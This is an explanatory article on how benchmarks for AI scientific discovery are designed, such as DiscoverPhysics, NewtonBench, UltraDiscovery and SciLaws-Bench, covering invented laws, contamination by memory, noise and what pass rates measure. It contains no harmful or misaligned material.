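# Benchmarks for AI-driven scientific discovery: how they are built, how memory contaminates them and what a pass rate shows

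## What a discovery benchmark asks an agent to do

A discovery benchmark tests whether an AI system can work out a law or mechanism that the benchmark's designers know and the system does not. In most of these benchmarks, the designers write a small simulated universe, choose its rule and let the system experiment in it. In others, they start from the data behind a published study. Such tests have multiplied as laboratories and funders have begun to use language models for research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports that ARIA, a British research funding agency, has started experimenting with AI in science, including systems that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. It is hard to judge whether such a system has discovered anything when it works on a real research question, because nobody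 yet knows the answer, so benchmark designers use questions whose answers they already know.

### The parts of a run

A discovery benchmark tests an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop and can request experiments, execute code and submit an answer. The agent works in a *world*, which is a simulator or a prepared dataset. A *hidden law*, which is an equation or mechanism, generates everything the agent observes there and serves as the answer key. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one world, from the first prompt to the final submission.

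*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 worlds of moving particles whose forces deliberately differ from those of real physics. The opening prompt describes the agent as an expert physicist in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from our own. A short protocol then gives the format for requesting experiments. The agent learns nothing in advance about the force law or whether the world contains particles it cannot see.

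To run an experiment, the agent submits a list of measurement times and a list of test particles, each with a starting position, a starting velocity and a charge. The charge sets how a particle responds to a force, as mass does for gravity. The simulator moves the particles under the hidden law and returns their positions and velocities at those times, with some random noise on the positions. The agent can also write down a candidate law and use a fitting tool to find the parameter values that best match the data so far.

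Each run has a *budget*, a limit on experiments, rounds or computation. DiscoverPhysics allows sixteen rounds, and one round can hold several experiments. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of 80 worlds, each experiment uses up part of a fixed allowance. Without a limit, an agent could try every setting and never have to work out which measurement would distinguish two theories.

In DiscoverPhysics, the agent submits a Python function that predicts how the particles move and a short explanation in prose. The scorer runs the function on test cases that the agent never saw and measures the *prediction error*, the gap between the predicted and actual motion. A second language model, the *judge*, grades the explanation against a rubric that humans wrote for that world, which gives the *explanation score*. The run passes if both results clear a *pass mark*. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) instead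 uses a deterministic program, with no judge, to check the agent's answer against the hidden truth, and the tests in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) score forecasts of new experiments.

### Why an examination in known science will not do

Language models already do very well on questions about established science. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, specialists with doctorates score 65 to 74% and the best models score more than 90%, according to Wiemann and colleagues. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found them near saturation, meaning that models score almost too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them.

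Exam questions don't measure discovery. The science behind them was usually published before the model was trained, so a right answer may come from reasoning or from memory, and the score is the same either way. The examiner has also chosen the relevant quantities and supplied the data, so the model doesn't have to decide what to measure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models beat the average of human experts across more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but frontier models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, where the task is to reproduce whole astrophysics papers. Replication isn't discovery either, though it is closer to a scientist's daily work than answering exam questions.

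A more direct approach is to let a model do open-ended research and then judge the paper it writes. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates the cycle from idea to write-up, works this way. Wiemann and colleagues object that evaluations of such systems typically rely on a language model's opinion of the paper's quality, which doesn't show whether the system recovered a true mechanism. A reviewer who can't check the result may accept a well-written paper that is wrong.

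The benchmark's designers wrote the equation for the hidden law, so they can compute what happens in any new situation and compare it with the agent's prediction. Two people who score the same fitted function on the same test cases will get the same number. The explanation score is more subjective because a language model awards it, but the model can still compare the explanation with a description of the true law.

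### Two runs in the oscillator world

One of the DiscoverPhysics worlds, the oscillator, contains two particles. The first sits at the origin and exerts a force on the second, which the agent can place and launch as it likes. The agent also sets two numbers without knowing what they do: p₁, the strength of the source, and p₂, the inertia of the moving particle. Under the hidden law, the acceleration toward the source is approximately

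a = 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r

where r is the distance between the particles and t is the time. Without the cosine this would be a steady attraction that weakens with distance. With it, the force attracts at t = 0, vanishes at t = 1, repels at full strength at t = 2 and is back where it started at t = 4.

Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs in this world by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model and one of the two strongest agents in their tests. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in the agent's output.

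In the successful run, the agent first requested measurements across a wide range of positions and times, and saw that the particle's velocity oscillated. In round two, it requested measurements at much later times. In round three, it concluded from these that the force depended explicitly on time, and sent a law of that kind to the fitting tool. The fit supported the law in round four, and the agent submitted it.

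The failed run also opened with a sweep, but the agent looked at the early part of the motion and guessed that the force was steady and proportional to 1/r. It then asked for measurements at very short times. In round three it requested a fit, which returned an error, and in round four it asked for measurements at even shorter times. It submitted the steady 1/r law in round five, with eleven of its sixteen rounds unused.

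The formula explains why short times misled the agent. At t = 0.1 the cosine is still 0.99, and at t = 0.2 it is 0.95. Over such intervals the true law and a steady 1/r law predict almost the same motion, and the noise hides the difference. The agent was right that the force falls off as 1/r, but its later experiments kept testing that part of the law at short times, where the cosine's effect was too small to detect. It is hard to say whether a working fit would have rescued the run, because the tool compares a law with the data already collected, and the short-time measurements from round two matched the wrong law nearly as well as the right one.

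*LLM-IDEA* (2026) reports an audit of the public DiscoverPhysics worlds, run on the benchmark's own simulator, that rates the oscillator *identifiable*, meaning that the permitted experiments can in principle distinguish its law from the rivals considered. The experiments must run over a long enough timescale, a condition that *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) also states for this world. In a separate run, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, submitted the formula above, with the period of four and the coefficient of 0.8, and its prediction error was zero to four decimal places. The second Claude run could also have found the law if the agent had used one of its eleven spare rounds for a longer measurement.

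### From textbook formulas to invented laws

The earliest programs in this history looked for the formula behind a table of numbers, a task called symbolic regression, and had no experiments to choose. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, give the early example of Kepler, who had the world's best tables of planetary positions and took four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. For their own test, published in *Science Advances* in 2020, they took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and generated a table of 100,000 rows from each. A program solved a table if its formula minus the true one simplified algebraically to zero. Their program solved all 100, while earlier publicly available software had solved 71.

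That program combined neural networks, fitted from scratch to each table, with a search through strings of symbols, and it was not trained on physics texts. A language model is trained on many of them, so if a table's columns are named as two masses and a distance, it can write down Newton's law of gravitation without using the numbers. This is *contamination*, any route by which the answer reaches the agent other than its own experiments and reasoning in the run. Zheng, Tam and colleagues, who introduced their own benchmark in 2025, list the Feynman equations among the tests that do not prevent memorisation.

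The other weakness of a ready-made table is that somebody else has done the measuring. *DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a simulated laboratory. The agent, interacting mostly through text, moves around a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, picks up objects and applies instruments to them. The 120 tasks cover eight themes, from rocket science to translating an unknown language. In the reactor tasks, for example, the agent has to find out which property of a crystal sets its resonance frequency, work out the equation that links them, and use it to tune a reactor. A random seed changes the specific solution between versions of a task, so general scientific knowledge helps but the agent can't recall the answer from memory.

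In *DiscoveryWorld*, Jansen and colleagues score an agent on whether it completed the task, how many of the relevant steps it took, and whether it stated the explanation. In one reactor task, the explanation is that the frequency equals 96 times the densitometer reading plus 102. They also recruited eleven scientists with master's degrees or doctorates, who on average completed 66% of the tasks at the two harder levels. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 18% at each of those levels. In the conference abstract, Jansen and colleagues describe simulated environments like this one as low-fidelity compared with the real world, but defend them as cheap substitutes for experiments that would often cost too much to run.

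*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to discover *altered laws*, which are famous formulas with a change such as a different exponent. An agent that recalls the original formula gets the answer wrong. The agent picks the inputs, a simulated system returns the outputs, and the agent has to submit the formula. In later work with the benchmark, such as *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a language model judges whether that formula is equivalent to the hidden one. GPT-5, the best of the eleven models that Zheng and colleagues tested without a code interpreter, recovered 92% of the mildest alterations when the equation stood alone, and 30% of the hardest ones when it was part of a complex system. In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, also from 2025, agents study simulated orbits with a limited observation budget, and some of the physics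 differs from that of the real world.

Wiemann and colleagues thought these tests still revealed too much, because the agent knew from the start which variables mattered. Finding that out is often the hard part of real science, so their worlds include invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change with time. Other 2026 benchmarks cover new fields. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), for example, adds chemistry and gene networks, and for gene networks the agent has to recover a graph instead of a formula. Several benchmarks include both ordinary and invented physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a simulated room with three movable balls, where one scene obeys normal mechanics and each of fourteen others changes a single law. *SciGame* (2026) and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also cover both real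 and counterfactual worlds, which lets a researcher compare an agent's results where memory helps with its results where memory misleads. The nine models tested in *Unsatz*, from November, include GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than the models in the oscillator runs.

### What a score records and what a reader infers

A score records whether a submission cleared the pass mark in a particular world under a particular budget. The *pass rate* is the share of runs or worlds in which a submission cleared it. Readers usually want to know whether the agent can discover laws. The scores can settle that only if the answer did not come from memory and a flexible curve fitted without understanding the law would miss the pass mark. The result should also hold under a different seed, which it did not in the oscillator world.

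Jansen and colleagues found that success at a task did not always match understanding of it, in people or in AI agents. Scientists who got stuck sometimes resorted to brute force, such as trying every possible crystal frequency, which can start the reactor without revealing why it started. One of the GPT-4o agents completed 60% of the plant-growing tasks at the middle difficulty but stated the underlying rule in none of them. In the reactor tasks, the same agent never got a reactor running but earned 20 to 40% of the marks for explanation.

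A fail needs to be interpreted with the same care, because the agent may still have learned part of the answer. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) compares two methods on DiscoverPhysics. On the oscillator, the weaker method passes zero times out of five and the stronger one passes all five, but the stronger method's prediction error is about half as large, at 0.035 compared with 0.071. The pass count therefore understates how much the weaker method had learned about that world. It also treats the failed Claude run the same as a blank submission, although the agent had correctly worked out how the force weakens with distance.

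## Building a world with an invented law

The designer of a discovery benchmark can create a hidden law by changing a well-known one, having a physicist compose an unusual one, or using a program to generate laws in bulk. Zheng and colleagues, who built NewtonBench, describe a three-way trade-off between relevance to real science, the number of problems and protection against memory. Obscure laws from real research are relevant and hard to recall, but there are few of them. The two collections that Zheng and colleagues list contain four and five problems. Designers can get more problems by rearranging famous equations, for example by taking a formula for the energy of an oscillating system and asking for the mass instead. However, a model that has memorized the original can do the algebra without any data. A program can write thousands of formulas that no model was trained on, but they don't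 describe anything in nature.

### Altering a known law

NewtonBench starts from twelve familiar laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for the bending of light. Zheng and colleagues write each law as an expression tree, a diagram whose end points are variables and numbers and whose joints are operations such as multiplication. They change one or two items in the tree, which gives an "easy" altered law. One or two further changes give a "medium" law, and one or two more give a "hard" one. One of the three series for gravity runs like this:

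| Version | Law | Units of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | F = G m₁m₂ / r² | N·m² / kg² |
| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg² |
| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg⁴ |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 | N·m^1.5 / kg² |

The last column shows how the units stay consistent. In the real law, the square metres in G cancel those in r², and the kilograms in G cancel those of the two masses, leaving newtons, the unit of force. If the exponent of r drops to 1.5 and G keeps its old units, the right-hand side has units of newtons times the square root of a metre, which is not a force. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the constant new units. This works only if the law contains a constant whose units can be changed, so every law in the benchmark has at least one. The agent has to find the form of the law but not the constant's exact value.

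When the distance doubles, an inverse-square force falls to 25% of its strength, while the easy altered force falls to about 35%. The difference is simple to measure, but a model strongly biased toward the inverse-square law can still overlook it. In one run, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, measured a force of 3.34 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8, a fall to 35%, but submitted the inverse-square law anyway. In another run, with a code interpreter, it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found the correct one, 1.5.

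Each of the twelve laws has three series of this kind with three levels each, which makes nine altered laws per domain and 108 in total. Zheng and colleagues place every altered law in three experimental settings, so each domain has 27 configurations and the benchmark has 324 tasks. In the simplest setting for gravitation, the agent enters two masses and a distance and receives the force. In the other two settings, the law is part of a larger experiment and the agent sees only a quantity that depends on it. For the speed of sound, the agent sends a pulse towards a wall in a gas chamber and receives the time t that the echo takes. The prompt includes the formula t = 2d/v, where d is the distance to the wall, so the agent can calculate the speed v and study how it changes with the temperature and the gas.

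Consistent units don't make a law plausible. Another gravity series begins with F = G′m₁/r², which leaves out the second mass. Two unequal bodies would then pull on each other with unequal forces, contrary to Newton's third law. In one altered law of heat transfer, the heat becomes infinite as the temperature difference shrinks to zero. Zheng and colleagues sorted their 108 laws by plausibility and classed 70 as admissible, 14 as having minor violations and 24 as having major ones, so a designer who wanted only believable physics would lose about a third of the laws.

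### Composing a world by hand

Wiemann and colleagues built DiscoverPhysics around a simulator that accepts almost any force between particles. The force on particle i from particle j has the form

F(i←j) = F_mag(r, qᵢ, qⱼ, t) × r̂

where r is the distance between the two particles, r̂ is a direction along the line that joins them, qᵢ and qⱼ are their charges and t is the time. The designer chooses the function F_mag, which sets the strength. The simulator adds up the forces on each particle, moves all the particles forward by a small step and repeats the calculation.

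Each particle has a source charge, which sets how strongly it pulls on others, and a response charge, which sets how strongly it reacts to them. In ordinary gravity, mass sets both. With separate charges, a designer can create a particle that pulls on others but never moves, by setting its response charge to zero. A particle with a source charge of zero makes a good probe, because it responds to the forces around it without affecting other particles.

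The simulator directly calculates the force between every pair of particles, so doubling the number of particles requires about four times the computation. Most of the worlds have 35 particles or fewer, which keeps the computation small. Calculating forces directly lets the designer use a strange force law without first solving the field equation behind it. The simulator generates data on demand, so the benchmark needs no stored dataset.

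The positions that the agent receives include random noise, set at 5% relative to the variation in the test particles' motion. NewtonBench's measurements are exact by default. When Zheng and colleagues added a noise level of just 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12 to 16%. Applying the same noise level to every world can make some worlds harder than others. In a harsher test that also added noise to the velocities, Wiemann and colleagues found that explanation scores collapsed beyond 20% noise in a world with two particles, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept high scores at 50% noise in a world with 26 particles.

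Wiemann and colleagues have published eleven of their 22 worlds:

| World | Particles | Hidden law |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2 | Attraction proportional to 1/r |
| Coulomb | 2 | Attraction proportional to 1/r² |
| Yukawa | 2 | Screened attraction, which dies away exponentially with distance |
| Fractional | 2 | Attraction with an unusually long reach |
| Oscillator | 2 | Attraction that regularly turns into repulsion and back |
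| Extra dimension | 2 | Attraction that shifts between 1/r and 1/r² with distance |
| Circle | 11 | The fractional law, acting among a central particle and a ring of ten |
| Three species | 35 | Thirty fixed particles of three hidden kinds, one of them repulsive, and five probes |
| Dark matter | 35 | Twenty visible particles, ten invisible ones that also attract, and five probes |
| Ether | 26 | Attraction to the centre plus a steady drift in one direction |
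| Hubble | 26 | Attraction to the centre plus an outward push that grows with distance |

The agent's controls also differ between worlds. In the two-particle worlds it has the same controls as in the oscillator world, including the numbers p₁ and p₂. In the three-species and dark-matter worlds it can only place and launch the five probes, so it has to map the forces by watching how the probes move. The ether and Hubble worlds contain a force that no particle exerts, and the agent has to separate it from the pull of the centre.

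### The screened world, from equation to data

The Yukawa world shows what lies between a designer's equation and an agent's data. It starts from a field equation,

∇²φ − φ/λ² = source

where φ is the field around the first particle, ∇² measures how the field curves through space, and λ is the screening length, which Wiemann and colleagues set to 2. Without the second term, this is the equation of the gravity world, and the force is proportional to 1/r. The second term weakens the field with distance. In two dimensions, the resulting acceleration is

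a = A × (p₁/p₂) × K₁(r/λ)

where A is a constant and K₁ is a standard mathematical function, a modified Bessel function. Close to the source it behaves like 1/r. At distance 1 the force is 83% of what it would be without screening, at distance 2 it is 60%, at distance 4 it is 28%, and at distance 10 only 2% is left.

The agent sees only noisy positions and velocities, so it has to infer the force from how the particle's motion changes. NewtonBench's simplest setting reports the force directly. At distance 8 the force is less than 1% of its strength at distance 1, so a probe there hardly moves at first, and the noise hides the movement unless the agent waits.

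To detect screening, the agent must measure the force over a wide range of distances. Under a simple power law, such as 1/r², each doubling of the distance would reduce the force by the same factor. In this world, the force falls to 36% of its strength between distances 1 and 2, to 23% between 2 and 4, and to 9% between 4 and 8. An agent that measured only between 1 and 2 would find an exponent of about 1.5 and might stop there. In the sample answer Wiemann and colleagues print for this world, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, submitted a 1/r^1.5 law. That law would have been correct for NewtonBench's altered gravity, but here the judge gave the explanation 3 points out of 10 because it did not mention screening.

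### What the agent knows before its first experiment

The two benchmarks reveal different amounts about the law to be found. In NewtonBench, the agent is given the kind of law it is looking for, such as gravitation between two masses, and a function to complete whose inputs are already named. An input may have no effect, like the second mass in F = G′m₁/r², and the instructions allow for that possibility. But the agent never has to look for relevant variables beyond the named inputs.

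Wiemann and colleagues object that NewtonBench keeps the altered laws in the same family of functions as the originals. The objection is fair for the easy gravity law, where only an exponent changes. It is weaker for the hard one, which replaces the product of the masses with their sum, and for a version of Snell's law that replaces an arcsine with an arctangent. Even then, the agent can start from a textbook formula, which narrows the search.

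*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers vary how much prior knowledge the agent is given about the same problem and measure how much it helps. Wiemann and colleagues point out that the quantities the agent can control still have names. They add that Gravity-Bench only ever has two bodies, so it is clear from the start what can move.

DiscoverPhysics reveals less to the agent. Even the role of p₂ varies between worlds, since it is the second particle's inertia in the Yukawa world but strengthens the force in the Coulomb world. The agent still knows that the answer is a law of motion for particles in a plane, and the sample answers for the ether and Hubble worlds take an input called "masses". The opening prompt's warning about unfamiliar laws is also a hint, because a scientist faced with a strange result would not get such a warning.

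### How new is a law from a textbook?

Wiemann and colleagues concede that their worlds are "curated rather than genuinely novel". They designed the unusual physics themselves, and the systems have few particles and no instrument errors beyond random noise. Many of the ideas also have a long history, and language models have been trained on text about them. Hideki Yukawa proposed the screened force in 1935 to explain what holds the atomic nucleus together. Theodor Kaluza and Oskar Klein worked on a curled-up extra dimension in the 1920s, and most nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether.

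The agent's task is therefore partly to recognise which known idea fits the data. In the sample answer for the gravity world, Claude Opus 4.7 gave its constant a starting value of 0.15915494309, which is 1/(2π) to eleven digits. No one could get such a precise number from noisy positions, so the agent took it from the theory of fields in two dimensions, which it already knew.

Recognising a known concept can still be hard. Dark matter is one of the best-known ideas in modern physics, yet Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed every run in the dark matter world and never suggested hidden sources. Claude made the visible particles pull harder, and GPT-5.5 added a trap that pulled everything towards the centre or gave the visible particles fixed orbits. Both models must have had the right concept in their training data, so having it there was not enough to solve the problem. Scientists also explain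 most new data with existing concepts, which is a good argument for worlds of this kind. However, these worlds can't show whether an agent could form a concept that no textbook contains.

NewtonBench has the opposite limitation. No textbook gives a law of gravity with (m₁ + m₂)² in it, but the agent already knows that the formula relates a force to two masses and a distance. To test whether an agent can form new concepts, a designer has to hide more than either benchmark does.

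### Hiding the concepts

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the interfaces of earlier benchmarks determine much of how an agent will describe the world before it has observed anything. These benchmarks include DiscoverPhysics and NewtonBench, whose first author, Tianshi Zheng, also co-led *ULTRADISCOVERY*. The world in *ULTRADISCOVERY* is an imaginary workplace with five areas, for feeding, production, signalling, shipping and record-keeping. The agent can move, read an instrument, wait or carry out maintenance on an object, up to a total of 200 actions, and it gets back only instrument readings. The world resets every 24 clock ticks, and the agent keeps only its notes.

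A free introduction teaches the agent the theory that every visible object is a separate individual working at its own rate. This theory is exactly right for the objects in the introduction. Afterwards, exceptions appear in all five areas and the whole world stalls at the end of each 24-tick period, and the agent has to explain why.

Under the invented law, several visible objects can belong to one hidden individual. An individual acts once per tick and takes turns among its objects, so an object that shares an individual with three others works only every fourth tick. At the end of each period, scheduled maintenance gathers the 36 objects into nine individuals. Only nine objects can then act in any tick, which causes the stall. The introduction used objects that did not share an individual, so the false theory worked there. Each of the five areas also suggests a local explanation, such as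 limited capacity in one and a priority list in another. Only the shared individual explains what happens in all five, and the interface does not mention it.

When ten paid actions remain, the agent is told of an intervention it has not seen and has to predict three instrument readings in three different areas. Li and colleagues run the same world in four versions to separate two difficulties. The agent gets a document describing the hidden law in general terms in two of the versions, and it gets tables that bring scattered readings together in one version with the document and one without.

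Without the document, the eleven models in the main comparison rejected the central assumption of the taught theory in 46% of episodes on average, but none of them proposed the hidden individual. With it, they requested three times as many interventions but established only about one more of the world's eighteen findings. No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions, although a scripted route needs 39. The document supplies both vocabulary and knowledge about the law's structure, so the comparison can't show which of the two the agents lacked. The results suggest that the right concepts alone are not enough to solve this world.

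UltraDiscovery's law has no counterpart in a physics course, so an agent can't recall it. That novelty makes the benchmark less relevant to real science, because the law resembles a puzzle more than a law of nature. All the evidence comes from variants of a single world, and it is hard to know how an agent's success there would carry over to chemistry or biology.

### Leaving out the question

Every design so far gives the agent a task. In LongChang, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, the prompt only invites the agent to explore a glass room of balls and boxes, without mentioning that a law may have changed. Under the altered laws, for example, heavy objects may fall more slowly than light ones, or two balls may rise when they come close together. The agent can push, throw and carry things, and build its own instruments, such as a pendulum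 to check whether gravity is tilted.

In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten counts. While holding a blue ball, GPT-6 Astra noticed that the red one had started moving again. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and found the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. DiscoverPhysics can't reveal this difference between agents because its prompt already has them looking for a strange law.

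GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did both. Its rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt stated the discovery task, noted that laws might be altered and gave a clue about the scene. These hints were added together, so the experiment gives a rough estimate of their combined effect but can't separate them. The scene with ordinary physics tests whether models report a changed law when there is none. Across all models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this scene, either for claiming a changed law or for giving an unsupported account of normal physics.

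### Hand-made and generated worlds

Someone who composes a world by hand can build it around one idea, such as an invisible source, and arrange the controls so that the idea matters. This work keeps the collection small. Wiemann and colleagues say that each new DiscoverPhysics world needs someone to think of interesting physics and write a scoring rubric. With 22 worlds, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the pass rate. A program that checks answers against the hidden truth, as in Openhagen Worlds, removes the need for a rubric, but someone still has to think of the idea.

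NewtonBench lies between the hand-made and generated worlds. It alters laws mechanically, but three of its authors used strict guidelines to select its 108 laws. An alteration could not add variables, simplify the law or merely undo the previous change. The 324 tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because each law appears in three settings and the easy, medium and hard laws of a series share parts. An agent that struggles with one fractional exponent will probably struggle in several related tasks.

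LongChang goes further towards automation, creating new scenes without human involvement. A language model writes them by inventing laws based on existing ones, revising a scene or combining several laws in one room. Automated tests check that the simulated objects obey the intended law, a model reviews the results, and failed scenes go back for revision. GPT-6 Astra both writes and reviews the new scenes, and it is also the best explorer in the published results. A model might do better on scenes it wrote, which would skew rankings based on them. Having several models write scenes would allow this to be tested.

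Generation is most useful when a benchmark needs many fresh laws, for example because older ones have leaked into training data. It is less useful for widening the range of ideas. A program that varies exponents will not produce an invisible particle unless its author has included one among the parts, and LongChang's model builds new scenes from mechanisms in earlier ones.

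## Building a task from published research

Designers who invent a law know the answer for certain, but no working scientist needs that answer. Other designers start from published papers, which supply real measurements, constraints that a good answer must respect, and a question that somebody thought worth studying. In one such task, the agent gets 799 measurements, in 42 separate series, of how much carbon dioxide a solid takes up as the pressure rises. A sensible formula has to level off at high pressure, when the solid can hold no more.

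The drawback of building tasks from published research is that the answers are already in print, often in text the agent was trained on. According to *SciGame*, few benchmarks include relations published after a model's knowledge cutoff, and tasks built from papers tend to mix discovering laws with programming and replication.

Curation also takes a lot of work. For *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 experiments from the literature to make seven tasks about predicting how AI models perform at larger scale. Nine experts, all professors or senior doctoral students, validated the 102 tasks in *ScienceAgentBench*, which come from 44 peer-reviewed papers. Altering a textbook formula, as NewtonBench does, doesn't require collecting experiments or papers.

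In DiscoverPhysics, the "paper worlds" are the eleven worlds that Wiemann and colleagues describe in their paper, such as the oscillator and the dark matter world. None of them comes from data in the research literature. The benchmark's other eleven worlds are private, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*.

### From 381 papers to 118 problems

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* presents SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems that Yiming Huang, Ziche Liu and colleagues drew from 381 papers. The papers supplied 291 candidate laws and roughly eight million data points. The problems cover six disciplines and range from nuclear physics to trade between countries. Huang and colleagues describe them as ongoing research rather than textbook examples, although a few are standard textbook material, such as the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light.

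A language model helped to search for papers with matching datasets and did the first screening, and people checked the most important decisions. Each problem had to meet three criteria:

- The paper gives an established law in closed form, meaning a formula that one can write down and evaluate directly. Enough scientific constraints on the law must also be known to test whether a rival formula makes sense.
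- The dataset is public and has enough observations for a reliable evaluation.
- No input gives away the target, and at least one published formula predicts better than a naive baseline.

The last criterion guards against two kinds of useless task. If one column of the data was calculated from the target, an agent could reverse the calculation and predict perfectly. If no published formula beats a crude guess, such as the average of the data, the inputs may not contain enough information to find a law.

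Huang and colleagues also gave priority to topics where the published laws leave room for improvement. This makes the tasks more interesting, but they are not a random sample of science. Agents probably beat published formulas more often on these problems than they would elsewhere.

The curators then turn the papers into tasks that a program can score. Software converts each paper to plain text and extracts the relevant details, and the curators merge and standardise the data tables. They rewrite every published formula as a Python function so the scorer can run it on the same data as an agent's submission. Human reviewers check the critical parts against the original papers, including which data column corresponds to each symbol in the formula. Mistakes here would distort the results. For example, if a curator entered temperatures in Celsius into a formula that expects kelvin, the formula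 would score badly and an agent could beat it without discovering anything.

The curators then decide which data to hold back for testing. In a task about the proton's electric form factor, which describes how the proton's charge is spread out, the agent sees 37 measurements from relatively gentle collisions, with a squared momentum transfer between 0.007 and 1.83. The test data cover harder collisions, from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, tried six kinds of formula. All six matched the training data about equally well, but at the far end of the test range their predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. A test set drawn at random from the same range as the training data would have hidden these differences.

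In 52 of the problems, the data fall into groups, and one formula has to fit every group, though a few of its constants can vary between groups. In the optical dispersion task, for example, the formula relates a crystal's refractive index to the wavelength of light. The agent sees data from eleven crystals, and the curators hold out three others. For each of those three, the scorer fits the constants to some of the measurements and tests the formula on the rest.

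The last part of the package is a rubric that lists properties from the source literature that a sound law should have. One item might require that the output never goes negative, and another that it rises steadily with a certain input. The curators finalize the rubric before any agent attempts the task.

### Asking for a better law than the published one

The benchmark uses the same 118 problems in two settings. In SciLaws-Real, the agent gets the real training data and has to find a formula that predicts the held-out data better than the published formulas do. It has up to 30 turns and can analyse the data in Python, but it can't collect more. The prompt gives the range of inputs in the test data, so the agent knows when it has to extrapolate.

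For most measures of error, the score for fit is

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the submission / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of zero. A submission that ties the best published formula gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one with at least twice the published formula's error gets 0. GPT-6 had the highest average of the fourteen models, at 0.513, and GPT-5.5 was the only other model above 0.5. These averages don't mean that the two models usually tie the published law, because wins on some problems offset failures on others. On the proton task, eight of the fourteen models scored zero.

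The reference depends on which formulas the curators found in the literature. If they missed a better one, an agent could score above 0.5 without improving on what scientists already knew. Nobody knows the true law behind most of these datasets, so a good fit can't by itself show that the agent has found it.

The rubric gives a separate validity score. A judge model runs the submitted formula on chosen inputs, reads its code and marks each item as met or not. Every task also has a check for hidden constants, which sets the validity score to zero if the submission contains a lookup table or far too many fitted constants. On a task about how gold captures neutrons, the model Qwen3.7-Max submitted the formula with the best fit, at 0.73. The formula included a second resonance (a sharp peak in the capture rate) that does not exist in the data. It met two of the five rubric items and failed the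 check for hidden constants, so its validity score was zero.

### Hiding a new variant in a simulator

In SciLaws-Parallel, the agent starts with no data and runs experiments on a simulator. The simulator follows a new variant of a published law, so the designers know the right answer even though it hasn't been published.

To make the variant, Huang and colleagues first choose the published formula whose errors show the least pattern, which is not always the one with the smallest errors. If the errors rise and fall as an input changes, the formula is missing something systematic. Several AI agents then propose changes to the chosen formula's structure, such as an extra term. In a formula for earthquake shaking, that term might describe how the ground absorbs energy over distance. Automated checks remove variants that fit the real data poorly or break the scientific constraints. A judge model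 chooses among the rest based on simplicity, physical plausibility and consistency with the source problem.

The simulator also needs realistic noise. DiscoverPhysics applies one noise setting to every world, but here the noise comes from each problem's own data:

1. Fit the constants of the hidden law to the real measurements.
2. Calculate the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the law.
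3. Subtract the local average of the residuals, which leaves only the scatter.
4. When the agent requests a measurement, compute the law's value at that point and add a piece of scatter from nearby real measurements.

The third step ensures that the answer key matches the simulated data. Suppose the real measurements are consistently higher than the hidden law predicts at high temperatures. If the simulator copied that pattern, its average output would follow the hidden law plus an unknown correction, and an agent that correctly found this relationship would lose marks.

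The output is therefore

y = F(x) + α × scatter

where F is the hidden law and α is a number no greater than 1. For problems that span several powers of ten, the same formula applies to the logarithm of y. The designers set α so that the variance of the noise is at most one ninth of the variance of the law's own values. If the real scatter had a variance one third as large as the law's, for example, α would be √(1/3), and the simulator would shrink the noise to 58% of its real size. Clean data keep their original noise. The simulated experiments can therefore be easier to read than the real ones, which is a sensible concession when the number of measurements is limited.

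The agent can make up to ten requests. In total it can choose about as many input settings as the original training set had rows, or up to 100 if the dataset is small, and it can repeat each measurement three times. The simulator draws the scatter for each measurement independently from a neighbourhood of real records, so it doesn't reproduce errors that depend on earlier ones, as errors in time series often do.

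A judge compares the structure of the submitted formula with that of the hidden law and gives one of five scores:

| Score | What the agent recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or an invalid submission |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
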